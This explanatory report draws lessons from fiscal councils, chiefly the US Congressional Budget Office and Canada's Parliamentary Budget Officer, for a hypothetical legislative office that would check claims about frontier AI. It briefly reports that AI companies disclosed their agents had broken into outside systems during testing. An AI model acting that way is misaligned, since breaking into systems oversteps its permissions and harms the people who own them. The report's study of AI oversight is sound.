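# Lessons from fiscal councils for independent AI evaluation in legislatures

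## What fiscal councils do and why legislatures might want the same for AI

A fiscal council is a public body, independent of party politics, that analyses or forecasts a country's public finances. Governments write budgets and hold most of the information needed to judge them, including tax records, departments' spending plans and the assumptions behind the growth forecast. They also have an incentive to be optimistic, because a finance minister who predicts strong growth can promise new spending without admitting to new borrowing. Legislators have to vote on the budget, but few could redo the calculations themselves. A fiscal council redoes or at least checks them and publishes its findings.

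Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face much the same difficulty. The companies that build the most capable systems know the most about them, and stand to gain or lose by what legislators believe. Governments buy and promote AI, and some also test it. Many legislatures can already ask independent economists to check a minister's claims about money. Whether they could also have independent technical staff to check claims about AI is a newer question, and the experience of fiscal councils is the closest evidence available.

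The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 fiscal councils in operation at the end of 2024, more than three times the number before the global financial crisis. The smallest had a staff of three and the largest more than 200. To be included, a council must be permanent, have a mandate to assess the government's fiscal plans and performance, and do so publicly and free of partisan influence. The compilers removed a finance committee of Vietnam's National Assembly under the last condition because it resembled a party committee.

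Some fiscal councils sit under the executive, while others, called parliamentary budget offices, belong to the legislature and work mainly for its members. Of the 38 mostly wealthy countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 29 have at least one fiscal council. The OECD counts 35 national bodies in all, ten of which are parliamentary budget offices. Unlike public auditors, who examine money after the government has spent it, fiscal councils look ahead.

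Hardly any fiscal councils can block a budget, so they exert influence by publishing. If a council's forecast is gloomier than the minister's, journalists and opposition members can quote it, and ignoring it damages the minister's reputation. In some countries the council's forecast is also used directly in the budget. Even so, Casey (2026), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, a presentation by an OECD economist, describes the relationship with finance ministries as lopsided, because the ministries have the information, have more staff and are closer to the politicians.

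### Baselines and costings

Much of a fiscal council's daily work is comparing proposed policies with a baseline, which is a projection of what happens if nothing changes. A costing estimates how much a proposed policy or bill would add to or take from public finances, and it means little without the baseline. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (2025) describes the baseline as the total cost of the policies already in place, and the costing as the amount by which a new policy changes that total.

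Suppose a country spends 100 million crowns on school meals this year. Pupil numbers are rising, so under existing law the programme will cost 104, 108, 112 and 116 million over the next four years, for a baseline total of 440 million. A minister proposes to hold spending at 105 million a year, or 420 million in total. Measured against the baseline, the proposal saves 20 million. But four years at today's level would cost 400 million, so the minister can also accurately announce an increase of 20 million.

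If the minister's department assumes faster growth in pupil numbers, so that the baseline is 460 million, the saving doubles to 40 million even though the bill hasn't changed. Whoever sets the baseline therefore has a good deal of control over the estimated saving, which is why legislatures want someone other than the minister to set it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the US Congress's own fiscal council, describes the baseline as a neutral benchmark for judging legislation in *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*. CBO also explains that every estimate starts from the same set of assumptions, so members can compare rival bills on the same subject.

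### The OECD's nine headings

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2014) is the standard statement of how to set up such a body so that it lasts. "Independent fiscal institution" is the OECD's name for a fiscal council of any type. The text contains 22 principles under nine headings, which in plain words come to this:

| Heading | What the OECD asks for |
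|---|---|
| Local ownership | Parties across the spectrum support the body, and its design suits the country's own law and politics. Nobody transplants a foreign model. |
| Independence and non-partisanship | Leaders and staff get their posts on merit. Legislation sets the leaders' terms, preferably out of step with elections, and the grounds for dismissing them. The body makes no policy. |
| Mandate | Legislation states what the body produces and who may ask for it. The body can also start work on its own initiative, and its tasks connect to the budget process. |
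| Resources | The money matches the mandate. The budget is public and preferably covers several years. |
| Relationship with the legislature | Reports arrive in time for the debate, and the body's leaders answer questions in committee. |
| Access to information | Legislation guarantees full and timely access to the relevant information, including the methods and assumptions behind the government's figures, and spells out any exceptions. |
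| Transparency | The body publishes its analysis, data and methods in its own name, and major reports come out on dates it sets in advance. |
| Communication | The body builds channels to the press and the public from the start. |
| External evaluation | Outside experts review the body's work. |

Much depends on two of these, the access right and the link to the budget process. An access right is a legal entitlement to obtain information from those who hold it. The OECD treats guaranteeing this right as a special duty of the legislator, because the government will know more than the council however well funded the council is. Where the material is sensitive, the OECD suggests safeguards such as security clearance for staff. The link to the budget process is an example of a procedural hook, a rule that makes a body's analysis a required step in a decision so that nobody can simply ignore it.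 A council with neither can still write good reports, but it depends on others to supply the facts and to take notice.

External evaluation is the last item on the list. The OECD's reason for it is that "independence requires accountability", which applies to any watchdog. A body that tells ministers they are wrong needs some way to discover its own mistakes.

The nine headings are best read as a set of questions that experienced people have learned to ask. The OECD uses them as a working checklist. In commenting on a bill for a fiscal council in Northern Ireland, OECD (2025) went through the principles one by one and found that the bill had no framework for the council's dealings with the legislature and no provision for engaging the press or public. OECD reviewers have since assessed Canada's office against the same principles. But the principles rest on the judgement of practitioners,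 and the heads and deputy heads of fiscal councils who helped to draft them may be expected to favour secure terms and adequate budgets. In a 2022 follow-up, the OECD admitted that the evidence was still thin on what makes communication effective and how much money is enough for a given mandate. The OECD also does not say that every country should have a fiscal council, and it accepts that other arrangements may work as well.

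### Which claims about AI might need checking

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains them. AI evaluation means testing a model, or examining evidence about it, to establish what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. A legislative AI evaluation office, which is hypothetical for now, would give a legislature its own staff to check claims about frontier AI.

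In September 2026, a senator who wanted to know how dangerous AI models were could choose among confident answers from people with a stake in the matter. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the head of the developer Anthropic called on the industry to slow down that month, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. AI companies disclosed that their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside systems during testing. President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and then, on September 29, signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the companies' leaders. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

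Developers make claims about what their models can and cannot do, such as that a model can do a lawyer's research or that it cannot help an amateur make a weapon. A model that seems powerful helps its developer with investors and customers, while one that seems harmless may help it with regulators. Even a warning is partly a claim about capability, and a legislator has no easy way to tell whether the developer is being candid or serving its own interests.

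AI companies also make claims about safety, for instance that their safeguards hold or that an incident did no serious harm. In Illinois in the spring of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on what happens when a frontier model contributes to a disaster. Munis (2026), in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, describes the OpenAI-backed bill as one that would not hold developers liable even if 100 or more people were killed or seriously injured. The bill Anthropic supported would make developers publish a safety plan and would set up a system for reporting incidents. A state legislator choosing between the bills would want to know how likely such a disaster is and whether published safety plans change what companies do. Both companies have views on these questions, but both also have a stake in the outcome.

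Governments also make claims about AI. A minister may tell parliament that AI will save a billion in administrative costs over five years and write the saving into the budget. A fiscal council could check the arithmetic, but the figure assumes that the software can do the clerks' work to an acceptable standard, which economists are badly placed to test. A government that runs its own testing body may also report that a model has passed. Even if the testers are excellent, the legislature would be hearing about their results from an executive that wants investment, a defence contract, or to be proved right.

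### Where lawmakers get their AI advice

The US Congress is the best-documented case. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes staff who arrive at a think tank whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI. Meanwhile, the drafts are long. One framework for frontier models, which two House members released in June 2026, ran to nearly 270 pages.

Company briefings fill much of the gap, and fellowships fill some of the rest. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff and co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics complain that such programmes often have ties to the industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise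 Institute, another think tank, thinks they do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire.

Congress has general research services. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions on any subject. The Government Accountability Office is chiefly an auditor, but it also has a technology assessment team, which studies a technology's likely effects and the policy options it raises for lawmakers. Congress abolished its dedicated technology office in the 1990s. Germany kept its equivalent, and the German parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT launched.

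The AI lobby, by contrast, is large and growing. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, used federal lobbying disclosures to identify 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. The count is generous in including anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles even once, but its word search misses filings that described data centre work only as, for example, "energy infrastructure". The balance between clients may be more telling than the total. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of lobbyist-client pairings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, a record according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence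 Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

The developers' own spending on lobbying rose again in 2026. Munis reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) found from the filings that Anthropic had spent more by the end of June than in all of 2025, and that it lobbied on AI safety standards, among other topics. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It had spent $7.1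 million in the first quarter.

These sums cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on export rules and antitrust, and they do not show that the lobbyists' claims are false. Some of the companies want more oversight. But a legislator who hears from four interested parties still has no one whose job is to compare their accounts or, as Kosar told Transformer, to "help legislators understand what they're not being told."

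### Independent of whom?

Fiscal councils are mostly concerned with independence from the executive. The finance ministry holds the data they need, often controls their budget, and usually produces the figures they check. Placing a council under the legislature removes one of the executive's means of controlling it.

A fiscal council attached to the legislature can still depend on the parliamentary majority. In a parliamentary system, the governing party normally has the votes to set the council's budget and rewrite its statute, so a government without direct control may still have indirect control. The OECD's answer is non-partisanship, which it distinguishes from bipartisanship, where the parties are balanced but the members are still party nominees. The rules on who can request analysis also matter. The OECD prefers that requests come from committees instead of individual members, which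 protects a small staff from overload, but where the majority runs the committees, the opposition may struggle to get its requests made. In Australia, any member of parliament can request a costing.

The fiscal principles barely cover independence from companies, beyond strict conflict-of-interest rules for a council's leaders. Governments write budgets, so there was little reason to cover it. For AI, it could be the hardest of the three kinds of independence to secure. Developers hold the models and the test results, and they can offer an evaluator's staff salaries that no legislature will match. An office could be fair to all parties and free from ministers' control, yet still see only what a developer chose to show it and rely on analysts who hoped to work for that developer next.

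## The US Congressional Budget Office

Congress created CBO in 1974, during a fight with President Richard Nixon over who controlled federal spending. A 1921 law had made the president responsible for proposing a comprehensive budget each year and had given him a bureau of specialists to prepare it. Congress had no equivalent. Each of its committees handled part of the budget, and according to the history on CBO's website, members could not develop budget information independently of the executive. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, they often distrusted the figures they relied on the executive branch to provide.

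In 1972 Nixon used this weakness to justify impounding money for various social programmes, that is, refusing to spend what Congress had voted. The Tax Policy Center's *What is the history of the federal budget process?* summarises his argument that Congress had no process for controlling the budget, so deficits might grow irresponsibly unless the president could block funds. Congress replied in July 1974 with the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act, which restricted impoundment, set up a Budget Committee in each chamber and created CBO to supply those committees with impartial figures. CBO opened in February 1975 under the economist Alice Rivlin.

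Congress wanted the office because it strengthened the legislature against any president, including one from the majority's own party. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, described an early test of its independence to British MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A Democratic Congress had appointed Rivlin, but when the Democrat Jimmy Carter became president, CBO published a review of his proposals that readers took as very negative. Members of Congress were surprised that the talk of independence had been serious.

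### Appointment, money and staff

CBO's legal protections are weaker than its reputation suggests. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 601. Establishment*, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to their chambers' majority parties, appoint the director after hearing from the Budget Committees. They must choose on fitness alone, "without regard to political affiliation", and the director must hire staff on the same basis. The term lasts four years and ends on January 3 of the year before a presidential election. The current term therefore ends on January 3, 2027, the day a newly elected Congress takes office, although a director may stay on until a successor is appointed.

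Either chamber can remove the director by passing a resolution, and the statute lists no grounds. Under the OECD's principles, the law should specify grounds for dismissal, so the CBO falls short of the standard on this point. One version of the bill that Congress considered in 1974, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *CBA, as Enacted*, set a six-year term and made the appointment subject to a vote of both chambers, but it also let either chamber dismiss the director. Neither chamber has ever dismissed a director, whose main protection is the embarrassment that a dismissal would cause.

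CBO is funded through the same annual bill as the House, the Senate and the Capitol Police, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). In *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, the current director, Phillip Swagel, asked a House subcommittee in March 2026 for $76.3 million, $1.5 million more than the year before, with 85 per cent of it for pay and benefits. CBO has about 270 staff and believes it needs 285.

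A budget freeze can weaken such an office without anyone voting to weaken it. When Congress extended the old budget instead of passing a new one for 2025, CBO put off hiring and computer upgrades, and paid for some services in instalments, which cost more than annual contracts. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2025) warns that a second frozen year would stop the office from replacing analysts who left, leaving gaps in whichever areas they had covered.

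### From bill text to published figure

Much of the work on a bill takes place before CBO produces a formal estimate. While committee staff are drafting, CBO's analysts give them rough figures, usually by phone or email, and keep those figures confidential until the proposal becomes public. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* explains that committees need this confidentiality so they can try out options and drop them. Once a full committee approves a bill and sends it to the whole House or Senate, the law requires CBO to produce a formal cost estimate in nearly every case.

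CBO analyzes a bill as written and does not guess how Congress might amend it later. Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that it matters to CBO that a policy exists word by word in legislative language. Campaign promises are rarely written in that detail, and an analyst who fills in what is missing has started to make policy.

Next, the analysts compare the bill with CBO's baseline, which covers ten years and assumes that current laws generally stay in place. They have limited freedom in preparing the baseline, because a 1985 statute sets many of the rules and CBO has agreed on others with the Budget Committees.

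The harder part is estimating how people will respond. Suppose six million people claim a benefit of $1,000 a year, so the baseline cost is $6 billion, and a bill raises the benefit to $1,200. Simple multiplication gives an extra $1.2 billion. But another 300,000 eligible people may apply because the payment is higher. The programme would then cost 6.3 million times $1,200, or $7.56 billion, and the estimate for the bill would be $1.56 billion a year. Analysts base the 300,000 figure on research, data and conversations with outside experts, but it is still a judgement, and two competent teams could disagree about it.

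By convention, most estimates leave out a bill's effect on the size of the economy, because most bills are too small to have a noticeable one. For very large bills, House rules have at times called for a dynamic analysis, which adds the effects on growth and their consequences for the budget. For tax bills, the statute requires CBO to use the revenue estimates of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a separate congressional body with its own non-partisan staff.

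The estimate divides a bill's budgetary effects into revenue, mandatory spending (which is automatic under existing law, as with pensions) and discretionary spending (which Congress must approve each year). It gives a figure from the middle of the range of likely outcomes and explains the basis for it. It also covers costs that the bill would impose on states, local and tribal governments and private companies. CBO sends the estimate to the bill's sponsor, senior members of both parties on the relevant committee and the Budget Committees, and posts it online soon afterwards. CBO published about 1,100 estimates in 2024, according to Swagel's *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*.

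### How budget rules give the figure force

CBO's estimates are advisory, but Congress's own rules give them force. Congress sets limits on spending and revenue in its annual budget resolution, and a bill estimated to break them is open to a point of order, an objection that it violates the chamber's rules. In the Senate, setting that objection aside generally takes 60 of the 100 votes. A sponsor whose bill comes out slightly over the limit therefore has good reason to rewrite it.

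CBO also reviews individual amendments. Before Congress passed the defence bill for 2025, CBO checked 3,563 proposed amendments to see whether each would affect mandatory spending or revenue, because the budget rules depend on those effects. For the following year's bill, CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Mission* (2026) reports 2,809 amendments from 419 members. Members needed an answer before the vote, and nobody could write a full report on each amendment, so the answer was often little more than yes or no.

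CBO must produce an estimate when a committee approves a bill, but party leaders can bring a bill to the floor without committee approval. Philip Joyce, a former CBO analyst who wrote a book on the office, gave evidence to the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Modernizing the Congressional Support Agencies* (2021) that a quarter of the bills considered on the floor had no estimate, a figure he found in CBO's budget documents. CBO says it almost always completes its estimates before a floor vote. The two statements may refer to different sets of bills, since CBO's legal duty does not cover those that skip committee.

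Capacity also limits CBO's work. *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) used the office's quarterly reports to count 395 bills awaiting an estimate in autumn 2026. CBO had completed more estimates in the third quarter than in the second, but the backlog still grew, and some bills had been waiting since at least March.

Some of CBO's influence is harder to count. Joyce said that several executive-branch officials had told him they used the prospect of a CBO analysis to keep dishonest figures out of presidential proposals. Joyce admires the office and was relying on interviews, so his account cannot show how often this happened. It is plausible, though, because an official who expects a public check can use it to argue against an optimistic colleague. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* judges CBO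 to be arguably the Act's most successful reform, and more influential than even its most optimistic founders might have imagined. It also finds that the Act has not brought fiscal responsibility. Congress has better information than it had in 1974 but has often passed laws that it knew would add to deficits.

### The rule against recommendations

CBO never recommends a policy. It can set out three ways to reduce a programme's cost and estimate the savings from each, but it will not say which is best or whether Congress should adopt any of them.

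Elmendorf explained the reasoning to the British committee, whose members worried that the press treated their own fiscal council as having a veto. He recalled that a senator had once told a CBO director in a hearing, "You are not God," and he agreed with the senator. When congressional leaders asked him whether they could do something, he answered that of course they could, and that the choice was theirs. He thought people who complained that nobody had elected him were right, and that this was why the office should offer analysis and leave decisions to elected officials.

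The rule also shapes how CBO deals with the executive. Elmendorf's analysts talked constantly with civil servants at the Treasury and other departments, but he never spoke with the head of the president's budget office or with any political appointee. This allowed the two sides to share technical information without giving political appointees an obvious way to pressure CBO.

Critics of this restraint object that CBO counts what a bill costs the government but leaves out its possible benefits. Joyce thinks this is unfair to CBO's wider reports, and he opposes routinely adding benefits to the cost estimates. He argues that an office that weighs costs against benefits comes close to saying what Congress should do, which would damage its non-partisan reputation. A legislative AI evaluation office would have to draw a similar line between reporting what a model can do and advising whether to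 allow its release.

### Three tests

CBO's first major conflict with a president over a central policy came in 1994, when Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Bill Clinton's health plan would have made most employers buy insurance for their workers through regional bodies called health alliances. The White House treated the premiums as private payments and expected the plan to cut deficits by about $59 billion over six years. Democratic leaders had appointed CBO's director, Robert Reischauer. In February 1994 the office concluded that the alliances' finances belonged in the federal accounts, because the government would be compelling people to pay. It also estimated that the plan would add about $74 billion to deficits by 2000.

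The argument over premiums was about what counts as government, so CBO had to rely on judgement rather than a forecast, and its decision hurt the party in power. The analysis also found that the plan would eventually slow the growth of health spending, which was good news for Clinton, but opponents had little reason to quote that finding. The plan failed later in the year without a floor vote in either chamber. Insurers and small businesses had also campaigned hard against it, so it is impossible to say how much CBO's analysis contributed.

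In 2017 CBO itself came under threat. Early in May, House Republicans passed a bill to replace much of Barack Obama's health law before CBO had finished its estimate of the final version. CBO released the estimate on May 24 (Waxman 2017), projecting that 23 million more people would be uninsured by 2026 under the bill. The White House attacked CBO's forecasting record. In July Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, proposed abolishing the division that writes the cost estimates, which had 89 jobs and a $15 million budget. CBO would instead have collected estimates from four think tanks.

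The House rejected the amendment by 309 votes to 116. All eight former CBO directors, appointed by leaders of both parties, had signed a letter defending the office. However, every vote for the amendment came from the majority party, and about half of the party's members supported it. If the rest had joined them, nothing in the 1974 Act would have prevented the amendment from passing.

The 2025 dispute was over the baseline. Congress had set most of the 2017 tax cuts for individuals to expire at the end of 2025. A current-law baseline assumes that they expire, so extending them adds to the deficit. Senate Republicans preferred a current-policy baseline, which assumes that expiring cuts continue, so extending them adds nothing. CBO estimated that the Senate's version of the tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years relative to current law, but would reduce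 them by about $0.5 trillion relative to the baseline that Lindsey Graham, the chair of the Senate Budget Committee, had asked it to use.

The choice mattered because the Senate was using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by simple majority but forbids it to add to deficits after the period the budget plan covers. Permanent tax cuts would have broken that rule if measured against current law. Graham maintained that the 1974 Act let him choose the baseline, and the Senate backed him 53 to 47. The Act does give the Budget Committees the power to determine the estimates used to decide points of order. CBO had done what the law required, and its $3.3 trillion figure was widely reported, but the majority used a different estimate to enforce the rules.

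The administration also argued that the bill would pay for much of itself through faster growth. According to Elmendorf, CBO found a very small effect on growth, and at least three outside organisations produced similar estimates, while the administration's was far higher. He thought the gap had hurt the administration's credibility, although the bill still passed.

### Accuracy and the critics' case

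CBO regularly compares its projections with what happened. Its 2015 review of revenue forecasts found that two-year forecasts had been too high by 1.1 per cent on average and six-year forecasts by 5.3 per cent, mainly because forecasters seldom predict recessions. These averages understate the typical error in a single year, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The review found CBO's accuracy similar to that of other government agencies, and CBO's periodic reviews of its economic forecasts have found them about as accurate as the administration's.

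In January 2001, CBO projected surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion over the following ten years. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.1 trillion. This is the largest miss and the one most easily misread, because more than two-thirds of the difference came from laws that Congress passed after the projection, including tax cuts and war spending. A current-law baseline leaves out future laws by design. The rest of the difference, still trillions of dollars, came from the economy and from technical errors.

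If CBO is not clearly more accurate than the executive, its value must lie elsewhere. Elmendorf said that its forecasts are not always right, but that everyone can see they are independent. That is useful when the two sides disagree. In October 2026 Swagel said it was "probably not plausible" that a strong economy alone could steady the national debt. According to Ma (2026), growth of 5 to 6 per cent would be needed, well above the 3 per cent in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view. Either man could be wrong, but Swagel does not have to defend the administration's policies.

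The critics want CBO to be transparent as well as independent. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, makes two main complaints in *25 Reforms for Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office*. The first is that a single headline figure hides how uncertain it is, so CBO should publish confidence intervals (ranges that would contain the true figure with a stated probability). The second is that outsiders cannot check the models. A bill, the CBO Show Your Work Act, would require the office to release enough data and detail for experts to replicate its results. The foundation also favours outside audits of CBO's software and methods, and reports a Republican proposal for a fresh vote on certain programmes whenever their cost exceeds CBO's estimate by a set percentage.

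Some complaints about CBO are really about rules that Congress set. A 1990 law requires CBO to value federal loans using the government's own low borrowing rate. On that basis, CBO estimated that the loans made in 2025 would cost $2.4 billion over their lifetime. It also published an estimate of $65.2 billion, using a method closer to how a private lender would price the risk, but Congress decides which estimate is official.

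In response to complaints about opacity, CBO can cite a good deal of published material. By March 2026 it had posted 24 collections of code and data online, and in February it had added the code for its tariff model. Most estimates with significant uncertainty include a discussion of it. This only partly answers the complaint about intervals, because a paragraph about uncertainty is easier to ignore than a range beside the headline figure. The foundation concedes that Swagel has been willing to engage, but it wants a statute because the next director may be less willing. CBO would find it harder to promise full replication, because some of its models depend on tax and personal records that it is not allowed to publish.

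### Access to data, and the 2025 breach

CBO has had a legal right to obtain data from federal agencies since 1974, but for most purposes it relies on their cooperation. CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) describes three kinds of legal authority for this access: a general provision that obliges agencies to supply information, specific laws that oblige them to supply particular data, and other laws that permit them to share data for work that benefits them. The general provision used to exclude information whose disclosure would break the law, which gave cautious officials a reason to hesitate before sharing data. The House Budget Committee Democrats' fact sheet *The Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act* attributes most delays to agency staff who wanted to protect sensitive data.

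Congress passed two laws in the autumn of 2024 to deal with this. The Data Sharing Act removed the old exclusion. Agencies must now hand over any available material that the director considers necessary, with or without a written agreement, as long as CBO keeps it as confidential as the agency would have to. Future laws cannot narrow CBO's right to this material unless they refer to that right specifically. The Data Access Act, which became law two days later, lets agencies give CBO personal records that the Privacy Act would otherwise protect.

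Even so, CBO can lose data by accident. It used to receive the incomes of student borrowers from the Department of Education. In 2024 the department began to get some of this information directly from the tax authority. Information obtained this way counts as tax data, which CBO has no right to see. Swagel told Congress in 2026 that the change would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of student aid, and asked for an amendment to the tax code. In 2021 Joyce described a more everyday problem. The law requires agencies to answer CBO but does not specify who in the agency must do so, so an analyst with a technical question may reach only the office that handles relations with Congress.

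The right also covers only the government. When CBO wants data from a private company, it has to buy them or negotiate a contract.

On November 6, 2025, CBO disclosed that intruders had broken into its systems. Axios' *Congressional Budget Office investigating hack of its systems* (2025) reported that the intruders could have accessed discussions between lawmakers and analysts about pending bills. Newsday reported that the Washington Post had blamed a suspected foreign actor, which CBO did not confirm. Swagel later described the incident as unauthorised access to some of the agency's emails.

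The Data Foundation's *Statement on the Congressional Budget Office Security Incident* (2025) noted that the breach came just over a year after Congress had widened CBO's access to sensitive data about people and businesses. That access depends on CBO protecting the data as well as the agencies do, so a breach gives officials who are reluctant to share it their best argument for delay. The breach was also expensive. Congress gave CBO $2.75 million more for cybersecurity in 2026 than the office had first requested, but CBO expects to spend over $7.1 million, nearly a tenth of its budget. With payroll costs also rising, it planned in March to reduce its staff from 274 to about 268.

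## Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada's Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006. The law entitled the officer to "free and timely access" to financial and economic data held by government departments. Some departments withheld data anyway. When the first officer asked a court to clarify the extent of his powers, the judge dismissed the case without deciding the question.

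From the mid-1990s, Canadian governments had an unusual habit of predicting smaller surpluses than they got. In its activity report for 2015–16, the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer recalls that some economists and politicians suspected governments of doing this for political gain. A minister who understates the surplus can turn down requests for money during the year and then announce what to do with the windfall. MPs had little expertise of their own to challenge the forecasts.

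### An officer of the Library of Parliament

Until 2017, the *Parliament of Canada Act* (2006) placed the officer on the staff of the Library of Parliament. The cabinet appointed the officer for up to five years and set the officer's pay. The officer served "during pleasure", meaning the cabinet could end the appointment without giving a reason. A committee under the Parliamentary Librarian could put forward three names, but the cabinet did not have to choose any of them.

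Kevin Page, a career civil servant, took the post in 2008 and soon fell out with both the Library and the government. *Canadian PBO Legislation Analysis and Recommendations* (2017), from the Institute of Fiscal Studies and Democracy, accuses the government of the time of limiting and then cutting the office's budget, denying it information and repeatedly challenging its mandate. Page heads that institute, so the paper gives his side of the conflict. But the OECD also lists disputes over information, tight budgets, staff shortages and friction with the Library among the office's early troubles.

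The government and some parliamentarians thought Page was going beyond his role. In June 2009 a joint committee of both chambers reported that he refused to attend Library meetings and would not tell the Librarian, his superior, how many cases he was handling. At least two ministers told Parliament that he had overstepped his role, and two committees declined to use their right to commission research from him.

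The wording of the mandate gave ministers some basis for a narrow reading. Any member could ask for an estimate of the "financial cost of any proposal", which could be read to cover money the government planned to spend but not money it planned to save. But the same Act required the officer to analyse the state of the nation's finances and the government's spending estimates, and it is hard to do either while ignoring cuts.

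### The F-35 estimate

In July 2010 the government announced that it would buy 65 F-35 fighter jets for about C$9 billion. The Department of National Defence estimated that maintenance would add C$5.7 billion over 20 years, for a total of C$14.7 billion. In March 2011 Page's office published its own estimate of US$29.3 billion over 30 years (the two currencies were then close to parity). Of this, US$9.7 billion was for buying the jets, and the rest was for operating, supporting and upgrading them. The analysts estimated the purchase price from the long-run trend in fighter jets' cost per kilogram. The department rejected the office's estimate and stood by its own.

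In April 2012 the Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, reported that in June 2010 the department had prepared an estimate of about C$25 billion for decision-makers. This was about C$10 billion higher than the figure in its public response to Page, which left out running costs such as crews and fuel. Ferguson also criticised the 20-year period, because the department expected the jets to fly for 36 years. In December 2012, after a review by the accountants KPMG, the government published a new estimate covering 42 years.

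| Estimate | Total | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence, for decision-makers, June 2010 | about C$25 billion | 20 | C$1.3 billion |
| National Defence, in public, March 2011 | C$14.7 billion | 20 | C$0.7 billion |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, March 2011 | US$29.3 billion | 30 | US$1.0 billion |
| Government, after KPMG's review, December 2012 | about C$45.8 billion | 42 | C$1.1 billion |

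The averages are crude, since the purchase costs much the same however many years the aircraft fly. Even so, the department's public figure differs clearly from the others. Ministers defended it by pointing out that Canada would have to pay for crews and fuel whichever fighter it flew. That is a reasonable argument about the extra cost of choosing the F-35, but it does not explain why decision-makers got the fuller figure and Parliament did not.

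Page's office produced an estimate much closer to the internal one than the public estimate was, without needing the department's files. But only an auditor who could read those files was able to show that the internal estimate existed, and by then Canada had held a general election. The officer's right of access was poorly suited to finding it, because the right did not cover cabinet confidences and an office cannot easily request a document it has never heard of. Evaluators seeking a developer's unpublished test results would have the same difficulty.

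### Page v. Mulcair

The 2012 budget promised C$5.2 billion a year in savings and about 19,200 fewer federal jobs. Page asked departments for details of the cuts, but only some provided them. Thomas Mulcair, the leader of the opposition, then asked him to analyse whether the savings were achievable and what would happen to public finances if they were not.

Page replied that there were doubts about his mandate, and that he would do the work only if the Federal Court confirmed he had the power. He asked the court whether he could analyse how achievable the budget's savings were and what their longer-term fiscal consequences would be, and whether he could ask departments how much they planned to save by cutting staff.

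Page and Mulcair both argued that he could. The Attorney General, representing the government, and the Speakers of the two chambers took no position on either question. They argued instead that the court had no jurisdiction, because the officer was part of Parliament, and parliamentary privilege keeps judges out of Parliament's internal affairs.

In *Page v. Mulcair*, the Federal Court (2013) rejected the privilege argument. Justice Sean Harrington reasoned that privilege covers only what a chamber needs to function, and the Speakers had not shown that Parliament would stop functioning if its budget officer could go to court. The matter was also not internal to Parliament, because Page wanted information from the executive. Harrington concluded that the Act was meant to protect individual members from the majority, because it let any backbencher of any party request an estimate. The majority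 could abolish the post by passing a new law, but until then "Parliament has no right to ignore its own legislation".

Harrington also had to deal with a 1989 ruling in which the Supreme Court refused to enforce the Auditor General's right to information about a state oil company's purchase of a competitor. The Auditor General's statute already provided remedies: the cabinet could order disclosure, and he could report any refusal to the House of Commons. Harrington saw two differences in Page's case. The budget officer's statute mentioned no remedy, and Page would have been acting for a single member, whereas the Auditor General acted for Parliament as a whole.

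Harrington concluded that he could answer the questions but declined to, because the dispute was hypothetical. Page had never asked any department for data on Mulcair's behalf, so no department had refused him. Harrington thought Page should have trusted his own reading of the mandate and demanded the data. If a deputy minister (the civil servant who runs a department) had then refused, the court would have had a real decision to review. Page seems to have held back because he wanted to appear neutral and avoid any impression that he was trying to coerce the government.

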